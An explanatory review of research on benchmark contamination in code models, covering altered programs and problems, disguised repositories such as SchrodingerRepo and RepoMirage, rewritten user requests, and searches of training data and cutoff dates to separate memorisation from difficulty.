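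Yang and colleagues also used contest solutions people had submitted to LeetCode. Older models were more accurate on solutions from before their training cutoff than on later ones, but the reasoning models showed essentially no gap. The researchers suspect that even newly written human code contains common patterns. If so, comparing old tasks with new ones underestimates the effect of familiarity.

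The near-perfect scores show little beyond an ability to follow code line by line. The programs are short, the inputs are small, and the changed code states exactly what to do, so a model can get the right answer without devising anything.

### Writing tests for a changed program

Newer models did much worse when they had to write tests instead of predicting an output. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took Java and Python programs from Project CodeNet, a large public collection, and kept those for which all of a model's tests passed. They then changed each program's behaviour, usually by editing one line, and asked the model in a fresh session to write tests for the new version.

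One of the programs reads a number n and then n strings, and counts the distinct ones. The researchers changed the loop so that it reads only n − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected answer of 10. The original program prints 10, but the changed one doesn't read the last string and prints 9.

The average pass rate fell from 100% to 66.5% after such changes. Of 119,163 individual tests, 23,977 failed on the changed program. When the researchers ran these failing tests on the original program, 99% passed and also ran the part of the code that had been changed. Almost all the failing tests therefore matched the program's old behavior. If the models had simply miscalculated, many of the tests would have failed on both versions.

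Haroon and colleagues attribute this to patterns from training, but the changed program alone may suggest the old behaviour. A program that reads n and then loops n − 1 times looks like a mistake even to someone who has never seen the original. The researchers asked for tests that pass on the given code, so expecting 10 was an error. But they did not explain what the program was for, and a developer who had shortened the loop by accident would find a failing test useful. The researchers could have separated memory from this kind of guess by making the same changes to programs written after the models were trained.

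The size of the drop is also uncertain because the starting score of 100% is a result of selection, as in the study that replaced words in LeetCode problems. It took 2,155 Python programs to fill Gemini 2.5 Flash's quota of fully passing ones, so some of these passes were probably due to luck.

The study also tested edits that left the programs' behaviour unchanged, such as adding an empty `else` branch or a misleading comment. These lowered the average pass rate to 78.9%. Subtracting this loss from the drop after behaviour-changing edits leaves only about 12 points for the change in behaviour. This is a rough estimate, because the behaviour-preserving edits touched more lines and some were meant to mislead.

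These averages are also hard to reconcile with the 99% figure. If tests often contain wrong expected results for a program whose behaviour is unchanged, many of the tests for the altered programs should fail on the originals too. The averages may count test files that did not run at all, which would also explain why only 20% of individual tests failed when the average pass rate dropped by 33.5 points.

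Pass rates varied widely between models and did not follow their general ability. GPT-5 mini kept a pass rate of 82.9% after changes to the program's behaviour, while GPT-5.2 fell to 56.2% and the small open model Nemotron-3-Nano to 40.7%. Haroon and colleagues read GPT-5.2's result as a sign of excessive memorisation, but the model could also have scored lower because it was more inclined to treat the edit as a bug.

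### Replacing the algorithm

In all of these tests, a small adjustment is usually enough for someone who notices the change. Other benchmarks change a problem so much that it needs a different approach. EvoEval (2024) used a language model to turn HumanEval tasks into new ones. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also starts from existing problems and creates more complex versions meant to defeat fixed solution patterns. It reports a 31.2% fall in performance among leading models. Because the new versions are more complex, the fall could come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or both.

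*AlgoBench* ties each new problem more closely to an old one. It starts from 300 competition problems whose best-known solution is on record. In one, the program must repeatedly find the sum of a stretch of a list. The standard solution stores running totals. For [4, 9, 7, 1], these are 4, 13, 20 and 21, and the sum of the second and third numbers is 20 − 4 = 16. In the altered problem, the program must find the largest number in a stretch instead of the sum, and must also add a value to every number in a stretch. Running totals can't give a maximum, and each addition makes them out of date. The new solution uses a segment tree, which keeps a summary of each block of the list and updates whole blocks at once.

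Other changes raise the maximum input size, replace the quantity to be computed or add a condition. For example, a program can solve the classic problem of choosing as many non-overlapping time slots as possible by always taking the slot that ends first. This rule no longer works if the slots have types and a schedule may switch type only a limited number of times.

A language model drafts each new problem, which must then pass four checks:

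1. The old reference solution fails, because it gives a wrong answer or runs out of time or memory.
2. A new reference solution agrees with a slow but reliable program on at least 1,000 small random inputs.
3. The text is not too similar to the original.
4. The new solution is as fast and uses as little memory as the problem requires.

Of 1,212 drafts, 598 passed. Besides pass@1, the benchmark has several measures of how a model solves a problem:

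- **Trap rate** is the share of wrong submissions that reuse the original problem's algorithm.
- **Optimal-time rate** is the share of all submissions that are correct and use a fast enough algorithm. A related measure gives the share of these that also meet the memory target.
- **Efficiency gap** compares how quickly running time grows with how quickly it should grow. If a program's time grows with the square of the input size and the target is linear growth, its ratio is 2.
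- **Constraint sensitivity** is the fall in pass@1 from the smallest to the largest input limit.

Software measures speed by examining the structure of the code and timing it on larger and larger inputs. One problem in the benchmark shows why passing the tests is not enough. It asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The models' programs passed every test by taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first, but this rule can give the wrong answer. With a limit of 10, it takes an item of weight 6 and value 7, which leaves no room for two items of weight 5 and value 5 that would be worth 10 together. The programs' optimal-time rate on this problem was zero.

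### How far the scores fell

These are the main results, as pass@1 in per cent:

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5 | 55.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 | 72.7 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3 | 55.8 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 | 30.0 |

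The last two rows are the most useful because *AlgoBench* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 52 problems each. GPT-5.4's drop has a margin of error of about ±15 points and is too large to be chance. For the other five models, the paper describes only 11 problems as fully verified, and with so few problems, a drop like GPT-4o-mini's has a margin of error of nearly ±40 points. The paper also gives a second set of scores for these five models, in which the average drop is 16 points instead of 31.6 and GPT-4o's score doesn't drop at all.

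These scores come from a prompt that allowed only code as output. With a prompt to reason step by step first, GPT-5.4's score on the altered problems rose from 55.8% to 69.9% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 56.5% to 74.1%. So part of the drop comes from writing the program before working out what the new problem requires. This fits the near-perfect results of the reasoning models on changed programs. But even with reasoning, both models scored well below what they had scored on the original problems without reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

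One experiment changed only the limit on input size, raising it from 2,000 items to 200,000 in six steps. Scores fell most between 10,000 and 50,000, where programs that compare every pair of items start to run out of time. Trap rates rose along with the limit. A person who reads the new limit carefully knows that the old method will be too slow, but the rest of the description looks the same.

### Reuse of the old algorithm

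The low scores do not prove that models recited old solutions, so *AlgoBench* includes a manual classification of 400 failed submissions by GPT-4o. In 42.3% of them, the model had used the original problem's algorithm, which often works on the visible examples but fails on hidden tests. Another 21.8% had a relevant idea but were too slow, and only 9% were ordinary programming errors. The paper also reports a "trap rate", an automatic measure of this reuse. GPT-4o's trap rate is 19.7% in one table and averages 40% in another, so reuse may account for between a fifth and two fifths of its failures. The rate was 19.2% for GPT-5.4 and 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, so by this measure most of the newer models' failures had some other cause.

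Another experiment made the old solution easy to copy by including the most similar original problem and its solution in the prompt, with a warning not to copy it. Many coding tools similarly search for related code and add it to the prompt. With this addition, the share of altered problems solved rose from 55.8% to 70.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 56.5% to 72.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their trap rates also rose, to 27.5% and 17.7%, which the paper presents as evidence that retrieval can increase copying.

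The conclusion doesn't follow for these two models, because the trap rate is a share of failures and both models failed much less often when given the example. As a share of all submissions, reuse of the old algorithm stayed about the same, going from 8.5% to 8.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 5.6% to 4.9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Gemini 2.5 Flash supports the paper's claim better. Its trap rate rose from 3.6% to 30%, and a change in the number of failures cannot explain an increase that large, though the result probably rests on only 11 problems. GPT-4o solved 63.6% of the altered problems with the example, but the tables disagree on whether it solved 50% or 72.7% without it, so it is unclear whether the example raised or lowered its pass@1.

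### Whether the variants are just harder or unclear

The altered problems in *AlgoBench* are often harder for anyone. A segment tree is more difficult to write than a list of running totals, and on average the new problems require algorithms whose running time grows faster. Recitation would produce large drops on problems whose new algorithm is distant from the old one, but these changes also tend to require more advanced algorithms. When a problem required a method that handles deleted connections instead of a simple search through a network, the pass rate fell to 22.6%, but most programmers would struggle with that change too.

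The benchmark's comparison of problems from 2020 and 2024 works as a control for difficulty. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original 2020 problems and 44.2% of their altered versions, a drop of 38.2 points. On the 2024 problems, which are newer than its training data, it fell from 63.8% to 40.7%, a drop of 23.1 points. Familiarity with the 2020 problems would explain the difference of about 15 points between the two drops. Greater difficulty in 2024 is a less likely explanation, because it should also have clearly lowered the score on the altered 2024 problems, which was only 3.5 points below the score on the altered 2020 ones.

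The estimate is plausible but imprecise. Three hundred source problems over five years is about 60 a year, and with one attempt at each, the margin of error would be about ±24 points. The proportional losses, 46% for the 2020 problems and 36% for the 2024 ones, are also closer together than the gaps. On these figures, difficulty explains more of GPT-4o's drop than familiarity does.

Wu and colleagues also compared the effects of familiarity and difficulty by having models add numbers in unusual bases. All four models did better in base 8, which is more common in computing, than in base 9, which is closer to ordinary base 10 and should not be much harder. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty, and they had no similar comparison for ThonPy, where the only alternative to counting from 0 was counting from 1.

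A model can also fail a badly worded variant by reading it in a reasonable but unintended way. Honarvar and colleagues had two experienced programmers solve one question from each template, and as a result reworded several templates and fixed bugs in the checker. The automatic checks in *AlgoBench* offer less protection, because they can catch a faulty reference solution but not an unclear sentence that the reference and the slow program both interpret in the same way. The tests for changed programs are the most vulnerable to this problem, since the models had no description of the intended behaviour.

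The output-prediction study best addresses both objections. A program and an input determine exactly one output, so the question is unambiguous, and the random programs show that the edits did not make the task harder. Its weakness is that reading a program is a different skill from writing one. Adding a matching set of source problems unfamiliar to the models to *AlgoBench* would test for recitation in writing code, but those problems would still need a well-understood best solution.

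## Tests that disguise a whole repository

The tests described so far use single functions or short problems, but developers also give coding agents whole projects. A project's repository holds its code, documentation and history. A model may recognise much of a well-known repository, including file names, class names and the order of the code. To find out how much agents depend on this recognition, researchers disguise a repository that has a bug, leave the bug in place and check whether an agent can still fix it.

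### How SWE-bench Verified scores an agent

Most of these studies start from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests). The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a more reliable subset of SWE-bench, an older benchmark with 2,294 tasks. According to SWE-bench's page, human annotators had checked that the descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable. OpenAI has since concluded that the set no longer reliably measures the strongest models.

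The agent receives the issue and a copy of the repository from before the project's developers fixed it. It can search, read and edit files and run commands, and at the end it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the files. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests:

- Some tests fail on the unfixed code and must start to pass.
- Other tests already pass and must go on passing, so that the patch doesn't break anything else.

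An agent resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes. One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django automatically creates certain display methods, such as `get_size_display()` for a field called `size`. If a developer had already written a method with that name, Django overwrote it. The fix makes Django check whether the method exists before creating it. A test that defines its own display method and checks that Django keeps it would fail before this fix and pass afterwards.

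The tests come from the change that originally fixed the issue, so they can require details that are not in the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models look for such requirements, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best submissions resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on a flagged task because it can supply a name or an error message missing from the issue.

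### What models recall without seeing the code

The most thorough disguise is SchrodingerRepo, the tool presented in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Before using it, Chen and colleagues tested how much the models had memorized about SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces of information and ordered them from broad to specific. The first prompt contained only the task's identifier and a few pieces, and the model had no access to the repository, the fix or the tests. The experts then added more pieces in each round and checked whether the model had produced correct details that were not yet in the prompt.

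Every model showed clear signs of this recall on more than 65% of the tasks. Sometimes the model named the right file or function or described the logic of the fix. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model reproduced lines of the patch or details of the tests.

If a model reproduces lines from a patch that are too specific to guess, that is strong evidence of memorisation. Naming the right file is weaker evidence, because identifiers such as `django__django-11999` reveal the project, and a model that knows Django well can work out where its display methods are without having seen the issue. Running the same test on new issues the model hasn't seen would show how often it can guess such details.

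### Four ways to disguise a repository

SchrodingerRepo changes the task in four ways, which researchers can apply separately or together.

A language model restates the issue in a different order and with different wording, leaving out details that the task doesn't need. A second model checks that no requirement is missing, and a human engineer reviews the result.

The tool renames the project's folders, files, classes and functions, but not Python's own functions or outside libraries. It splits each name into words and replaces each word the same way everywhere. For example, Django's class `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Ledger" replaces "Query" in other names too.

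The real files keep their names. A translator between the agent and the repository converts the invented names in the agent's commands into real ones, runs the commands, and converts the real names in the output back into invented ones. It records which replacements the agent has seen and reverses only those.

**Reordering.** The tool shuffles the functions and classes within a file, and the methods within a class. Python allows most orders, but some definitions must come after others. For example, a class must come after the class it is based on. The tool works out these constraints and picks a valid order at random.

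**Rewriting.** A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves in the same way, including the bug.

For reordering and rewriting, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests and kept a disguised version only if the tests that passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. For each kind of change, reviewers also compared 100 random tasks with their originals and confirmed that both versions described the same problem and gave equivalent information.

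When the agent finishes, the tool compares the final files with the original ones and submits the differences as the patch. The usual tests can then score the agent's work on the original project. Each task had three disguised versions, and the reported scores are averages over them.

### What the disguise cost

The table shows the percentage of the 500 tasks that each model resolved with one attempt per version.

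| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Restated issue | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| New names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Reordered definitions | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

With all four changes, the three models' scores fell by 8.4, 11.2 and 6.0 points. A fourth model's score, that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but this result isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues tested the model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. All four drops are statistically significant.

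Renaming had by far the largest effect of the four changes. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, renaming alone lowered the score as much as all four together. Restating the issue made little or no difference, which suggests that these models don't depend on its exact wording. The small effects of reordering and rewriting are harder to interpret because, to save time and money, Chen and colleagues applied these two changes only to the files or passages involved in the reference fix. The rest of the repository kept its familiar structure.

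The agents also took more actions per task. The average rose from 20 to 33 for GPT-5.1, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the two models with a detailed breakdown, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the repository, and the rest were for editing and testing.

In the Django task, for example, the agent searched the original repository's `django/db/models/` folder for display methods and quickly found the faulty line. In the disguised repository, the same code was in `storage_engine/object_models/`, and the methods had names like `render_size_label`. There, the agent listed folders, searched source and test files and tried to reproduce the bug. It produced the same patch, but took 217 actions instead of 37.

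Names also mattered most when agents answered questions about a repository instead of fixing bugs. On 144 questions about three projects, the full disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7. The score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which explored more, fell only from 73.0 to 72.4.

### The control on fresh tasks

These drops could have causes other than memory. `LedgerSuite` gives a reader less of a hint than `QuerySet`, and the translator could make mistakes that cause a correct patch to fail.

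As a difficulty control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of GitHub issues. All the issues dated from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, which resolved 17.27% of them, or about 19, both with and without the disguise. A disguise that made every task impossible to navigate or often corrupted patches would have lowered this rate sharply, so the result is good evidence against a large technical fault.

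The control is weaker evidence that the disguise made the tasks no harder at all. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of the tasks it could solve before. The same proportional loss on the fresh set would be only four or five tasks. The control's margin of error is about ±7 points, or eight tasks, if scores with and without the disguise correlate at 0.5, and about five tasks if they correlate at 0.8. Averaging over three versions narrows these margins somewhat, but the control still can't clearly rule out that the disguise is equally disruptive on both sets.

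The difference between an 11.2-point drop and no drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but the starting scores of 47% and 17% are too far apart for a fair comparison.

The number of actions is better evidence of familiarity because it draws on every task, not only the 19 solved ones. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the fresh tasks. Without the disguise, the fresh tasks took 16 actions on average, compared with 11 for the SWE-bench Verified tasks. We would expect this if the model could skip much of the exploration in repositories it knew. However, the two sets contain different projects and kinds of bug, which could also affect how much there is to explore.

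The control covers only GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, and nobody has checked whether its six-point drop would disappear on fresh tasks. Three of the four models are small or fast versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest agents.

The control also doesn't show what the model is familiar with. A fresh issue can come from an old project, so a model may know the project's layout without having seen the issue or its fix. Chen and colleagues found that the disguise added more work in older, widely used projects on the fresh tasks too. Developers who work on Django benefit from a model that knows its layout, so that knowledge inflates the benchmark score only when the score is used to estimate how well the agent would do on a company's private code. A memorised fix, however, is of little use to anyone with a new bug.

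### Knowing a repository without reading it

Renaming functions can make a model's knowledge of a library useless. In a controlled experiment, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*) asked seven models to update a program to the next version of Pydantic, a common Python library for checking data. The models could not access any files, so they had only the task description and what they had learned in training. When the researchers renamed every Pydantic function, 66 of 70 attempts passed exactly the same 24 of the 79 tests. Independent mistakes would not produce such consistent results, so the models were probably missing the same facts.

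Mohammadi and colleagues also invented four libraries that no model could know. Without files, none of 154 attempts completed the required update. When the prompt included the rules and the source code, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. A model can therefore get a fact it needs either from memory or from text it can read. An agent in a disguised repository can still read everything, which would explain why SchrodingerRepo makes agents take so many more actions but usually reduces the number of tasks they solve by less than a quarter.

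On SWE-bench Verified itself, the files an agent read before an edit did not predict whether it succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest this is because the models already knew the repositories. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because their measure counted only files linked by Python's import statements and missed other useful reading.

### Stronger models and repeated attempts

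*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects with more capable models and a milder disguise. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The 14 kinds of change included swapping the two branches of a condition, adding code that never runs and renaming local variables. File and class names stayed the same.

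To allow for chance, the researchers ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 disguised versions. Running it several times on fewer versions would have given a less precise average. With R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the average is

(Kσ² + ν) / R

where σ² measures how much the chance of success differs between versions and ν measures how much results vary when the agent repeats the same version. For a fixed R, the variance is lowest when K is 1.

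Each model ran with two agent programs on both benchmarks, giving 16 combinations. Scores fell in 13 of them, by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in six. If the disguise had no effect, chance would produce about one significant result. So the effect is real, but small and uneven. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the largest drop. The error margins treat the set of tasks as fixed, so they don't show how well the results would hold for other tasks.

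No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with one agent program and 5.5 with the other. A ranking such as the SchrodingerRepo study's, which is based on a single agent program, may therefore not apply when the same models run in other agent programs.

These results fit those of SchrodingerRepo, where reordering and rewriting code lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points and only new names lowered them more. Mahmud and colleagues didn't test fresh tasks, so their drops can't be attributed to familiarity. Some of their changes were also misleading. For example, they planted unused code that contained key words from the issue, and in one task many of these decoys appeared in Claude Opus 4.5's search results and misled it.

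Agents sometimes detected the disguise. In one run, MiniMax checked the repository's history, found that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and undid it. With many decoys, this happened often enough that the researchers limited how many they used.

### Disguises that add work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, deliberately made repositories harder to navigate. They wanted to know whether agents can connect information across files, because agents often solve SWE-bench tasks after looking at very little. GPT-5 had opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks that it resolved. The researchers made three changes:

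- They replaced direct imports with chains of four intermediate files, so that the agent had to follow the chain to find the code in use.
- They renamed the file that needed fixing, put a folder with its old name in its place, and added similar-looking fake files nearby.
- They moved fixed values, such as limits and default settings, out of the code into separate data files.

The programs still behaved as before, but eight models' average score fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 75.2% to 63.2% and Qwen3-Coder-Next from 69.2% to 42.6%. A programmer who had never seen the project would also take longer to follow four imports instead of one, or to tell the real file from its copies. Without fresh tasks as a control, it's impossible to tell from the drop how much the models had relied on memory, and Li and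 colleagues don't claim otherwise.

The researchers also turned the changes into separate puzzles. In one, the agent had to restore a missing link in a chain of imports. GPT-5 solved 11% of these puzzles, but 82% when it received a short explanation of how the researchers had altered the repository. Most of its failures therefore came from not working out the altered structure, since it could usually repair the chain once the changes were explained.

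The paper *RepoMirage* reports an even larger drop. The score of GPT-4o, a now outdated model, fell from 32.9% to 7.6% on 158 disguised tasks. The study changed the prompts as well as the repository structure, so the cause of the drop is harder to identify.

As with reworded problems, an agent that recognises a bug behind any of these disguises can still apply a remembered fix. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the inputs to code in real repositories and running it to get the new correct results. The model has to work out the value a test should check for, and the old value may no longer be right. These tasks measure how well a model follows code across files, but they don't require it to fix anything.

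### Changing the request instead of the repository

People rarely write to a coding agent in the style of a GitHub issue. *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, rewrites benchmark issues as user requests, using patterns from real conversations between developers and agents. *RealSWE*, by Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), points out that these rewrites change several things at once. A shorter, more casual request may also lack necessary facts, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it.

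Kim and colleagues separated the two. They first compared 718 real requests with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem, with at most a little extra context such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark issues were that sparse. They then sorted the sentences in each benchmark issue by kind of information, such as the observed failure, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug, so that they could remove one kind at a time. A language model rewrote the text in a casual style but kept code, error messages and file paths unchanged.

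The resulting benchmark has 381 tasks. All seven models that Kim and colleagues tested resolved fewer tasks with realistic requests than with the original issues. Scores fell by 6.4 points on average, with drops ranging from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. These averages cover three runs per model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of the models was among the strongest available.

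The researchers tested style and information separately on four of the models. Rewriting bug reports in a casual style without removing any information changed the average score by 0.0 points. For feature requests, the average score fell by 1.8 points, and no individual model's change was significant. Like the small effect of restating issues in SchrodingerRepo, this suggests that familiar wording contributes little to these agents' scores. However, the casual versions kept the original file paths and error messages, so a model could easily have recognised the task.

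Removing information had a much clearer effect. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and other extra information lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Also removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, a significant drop for all four models. For feature requests, removing the reason for wanting the feature had the largest effect, lowering scores by 3.4 points on average.

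An agent can fail a benchmark task because the request doesn't specify the desired behaviour. Suppose a user writes, "`second_largest` crashes on an empty list, fix it." The function could reasonably return `None` or raise a clear error, but the hidden tests may accept only one, and an agent that chooses the other fails. A real user could ask for a correction, but the benchmark doesn't allow that.

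RealSWE scores therefore drop mainly because the requests contain less information, whereas SchrodingerRepo keeps the information and removes familiar cues. Recall can still affect the size of RealSWE's drop. An agent that has memorised the original fix can choose the behaviour that the tests expect even when the request doesn't mention it, in which case RealSWE would underestimate how much a vague request hurts on private code. But a shorter request also gives the model fewer cues to recognise the task, so some of the drop may come from weaker recall. Making the same cuts to fresh issues with a similar starting score would help separate these effects.

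## What can be learned from released models

The studies described so far altered a task and checked whether models could still solve it. Researchers can also leave the tasks unchanged and look for evidence that a released model was trained on them. They usually can't check this directly, because most developers keep their training data secret. They also can't train a second copy of the model without those tasks for comparison. They have to infer whether the model was trained on the tasks from the effects this would have on its scores and answers, and most of these effects can have other causes.

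### Searching public training data

The exceptions are models whose developers have published the training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP in two public collections, the Pile and the Stack. The Pile is a general collection that includes code from GitHub, and the Stack contains openly licensed code. Pythia and CodeGen-NL were trained on the Pile and StarCoderBase on the Stack, but all three models are now outdated.

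Riddell and colleagues compared programs in two ways, because a search for exact copies would miss a solution with different variable names. They moved through the training data one character at a time, measured the edit distance between each stretch of text and the reference solution, and kept the 500 closest matches for each problem. They then ran these matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses that compares program structure and ignores names and layout. They counted a solution as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score of 100.

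By this measure, the Pile contained solutions to 3.6% of the MBPP problems and 12.2% of the HumanEval problems. The Stack contained solutions to 20.8% and 18.9%, respectively, even though it had already been filtered to remove text from both benchmarks. The true overlap could be larger, because the researchers searched only parts of each collection and looked for only one possible solution to each problem.

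The models did much better on problems whose solutions were in their training data, but those problems may be easier. A short, common function is easy to write and likely to appear in a large collection of code. To control for difficulty, Riddell and colleagues checked how models trained on the other collection did on the same problems. The Stack contained solutions to 104 of the 500 MBPP problems, but the Pile contained only two of those 104.

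| MBPP problems | StarCoderBase-15.5B (trained on the Stack) | CodeGen-NL-16B (trained on the Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 104 with a solution in the Stack | 71.2% | 11.5% |
| The other 396 | 33.8% | 21.7% |

The last figure follows from CodeGen-NL's overall score of 19.6%. If the 104 problems were easier in general, CodeGen-NL should have done better on them too, but it did worse. This is good evidence that exposure raised StarCoderBase's score. The same check doesn't work on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack.

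The comparison doesn't show that StarCoderBase copied the solutions. A problem with an exact match in the Stack probably has many similar programs there too, and the model could have learned a general method from them. The search can also count a near variant as an exact match. For example, Dolos gave a perfect score to a program that counts values of zero or less, although the reference solution counts values of zero or more.

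Seeing similar programs in training didn't guarantee success either. The Stack contained at least ten programs similar to the solution for adding n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on, but StarCoderBase wrote a function that adds up every whole number below n.

Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. Excluding every problem with a similarity score above 80 cut StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia-12B on MBPP from 23.8 points to 13.9, but did not change the order of the three models. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), however, reports that rankings differed between contaminated and uncontaminated benchmarks.

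### Comparing problems from before and after a cutoff

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can test for memorisation by comparing its scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest material in that data. If the model has memorised solutions, its scores should drop on the later problems.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects dated problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff can be compared. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters, released just after August 2023, did much worse on problems published after that month. GPT-4o also scored lower on problems published after its November 2023 cutoff. Both drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems. Perhaps the training data contained more LeetCode solutions, but LeetCode's problems may also have become harder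 around that time.

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark from Python to 12 programming languages. The ten best entries' scores fell in steps as the problems passed the models' training cutoffs, and stayed lower. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen the earlier problems in training. Harder problems should make all models drop at the same date, whereas exposure in training should make each model drop at its own cutoff. These ten entries can't separate the two explanations well, because they come from only three developers and their cutoff dates are estimates.

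*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for difficulty with control models whose cutoffs are later than every problem in the comparison. The control models could have seen problems from both before and after the tested model's cutoff, so a drop in their scores at that date should reflect harder problems. With invented numbers:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
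| Tested model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Control models | 80% | 72% | 8 points |

Subtracting the second drop from the first leaves 12 points to attribute to exposure. The real estimate for DeepSeek-V3-0324 was 5.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. Repeating the calculation with dates unrelated to the model's July 2024 cutoff gave larger estimates for April and May 2024 (7.9 and 10.3 points). The paper therefore doesn't claim to have detected an effect of the cutoff, although the pattern could mean that the model had seen many solutions from that spring.

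A model's accuracy may not drop sharply at its training cutoff, even if it has memorised a lot. People keep posting solutions for months after a contest, so the training data will contain fewer copies of solutions to problems released shortly before the cutoff.

The drop in scores after a model's cutoff can also disappear when the wording of the problems changes. *Test of Time* used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 *LiveCodeBench* problems so that the same solutions still applied. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had previously shown the drop, but they showed no clear drop on the reworded problems. If the later problems had only needed harder algorithms, the drop should have remained, unless o4-mini also made the harder problems easier to understand. A steady score over time is therefore weak evidence against contamination, at least when a language model has written or reworded the questions.

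*Multi-LCB* tests models on the same problems in different programming languages. On problems from February to May 2025, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% in Python and 2.8% in Rust. GPT-OSS-120B solved 71.1% and 70.5%, so these problems aren't much harder in Rust for a model that writes Rust well. Nemotron had no specific training in multiple languages, and its skill in Python mostly didn't carry over. Some of its failures may come from syntax errors or wrongly formatted answers, even where its algorithm was right.

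### What models recall about known fixes

If a model can supply details of a task that nobody has shown it, this is more direct evidence that it has seen the task. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of a GitHub issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the repository. OpenAI's o3 did best, with these percentages of correct answers:

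| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without file paths or import statements |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 63 |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59 | 50 |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55 | 47 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular SWE-bench tasks and also have special knowledge of the benchmark's 12 projects. The second conclusion is doubtful. Special knowledge of those projects should also help with newer issues from them, but o3 did only 4 points better on these than on issues from other projects, with a margin of error of about ±9 points. The paper's text says the ten models scored 50 to 68% on the newer issues, but its chart shows 43 to 59%, close to the 46 to 56% for the other projects.

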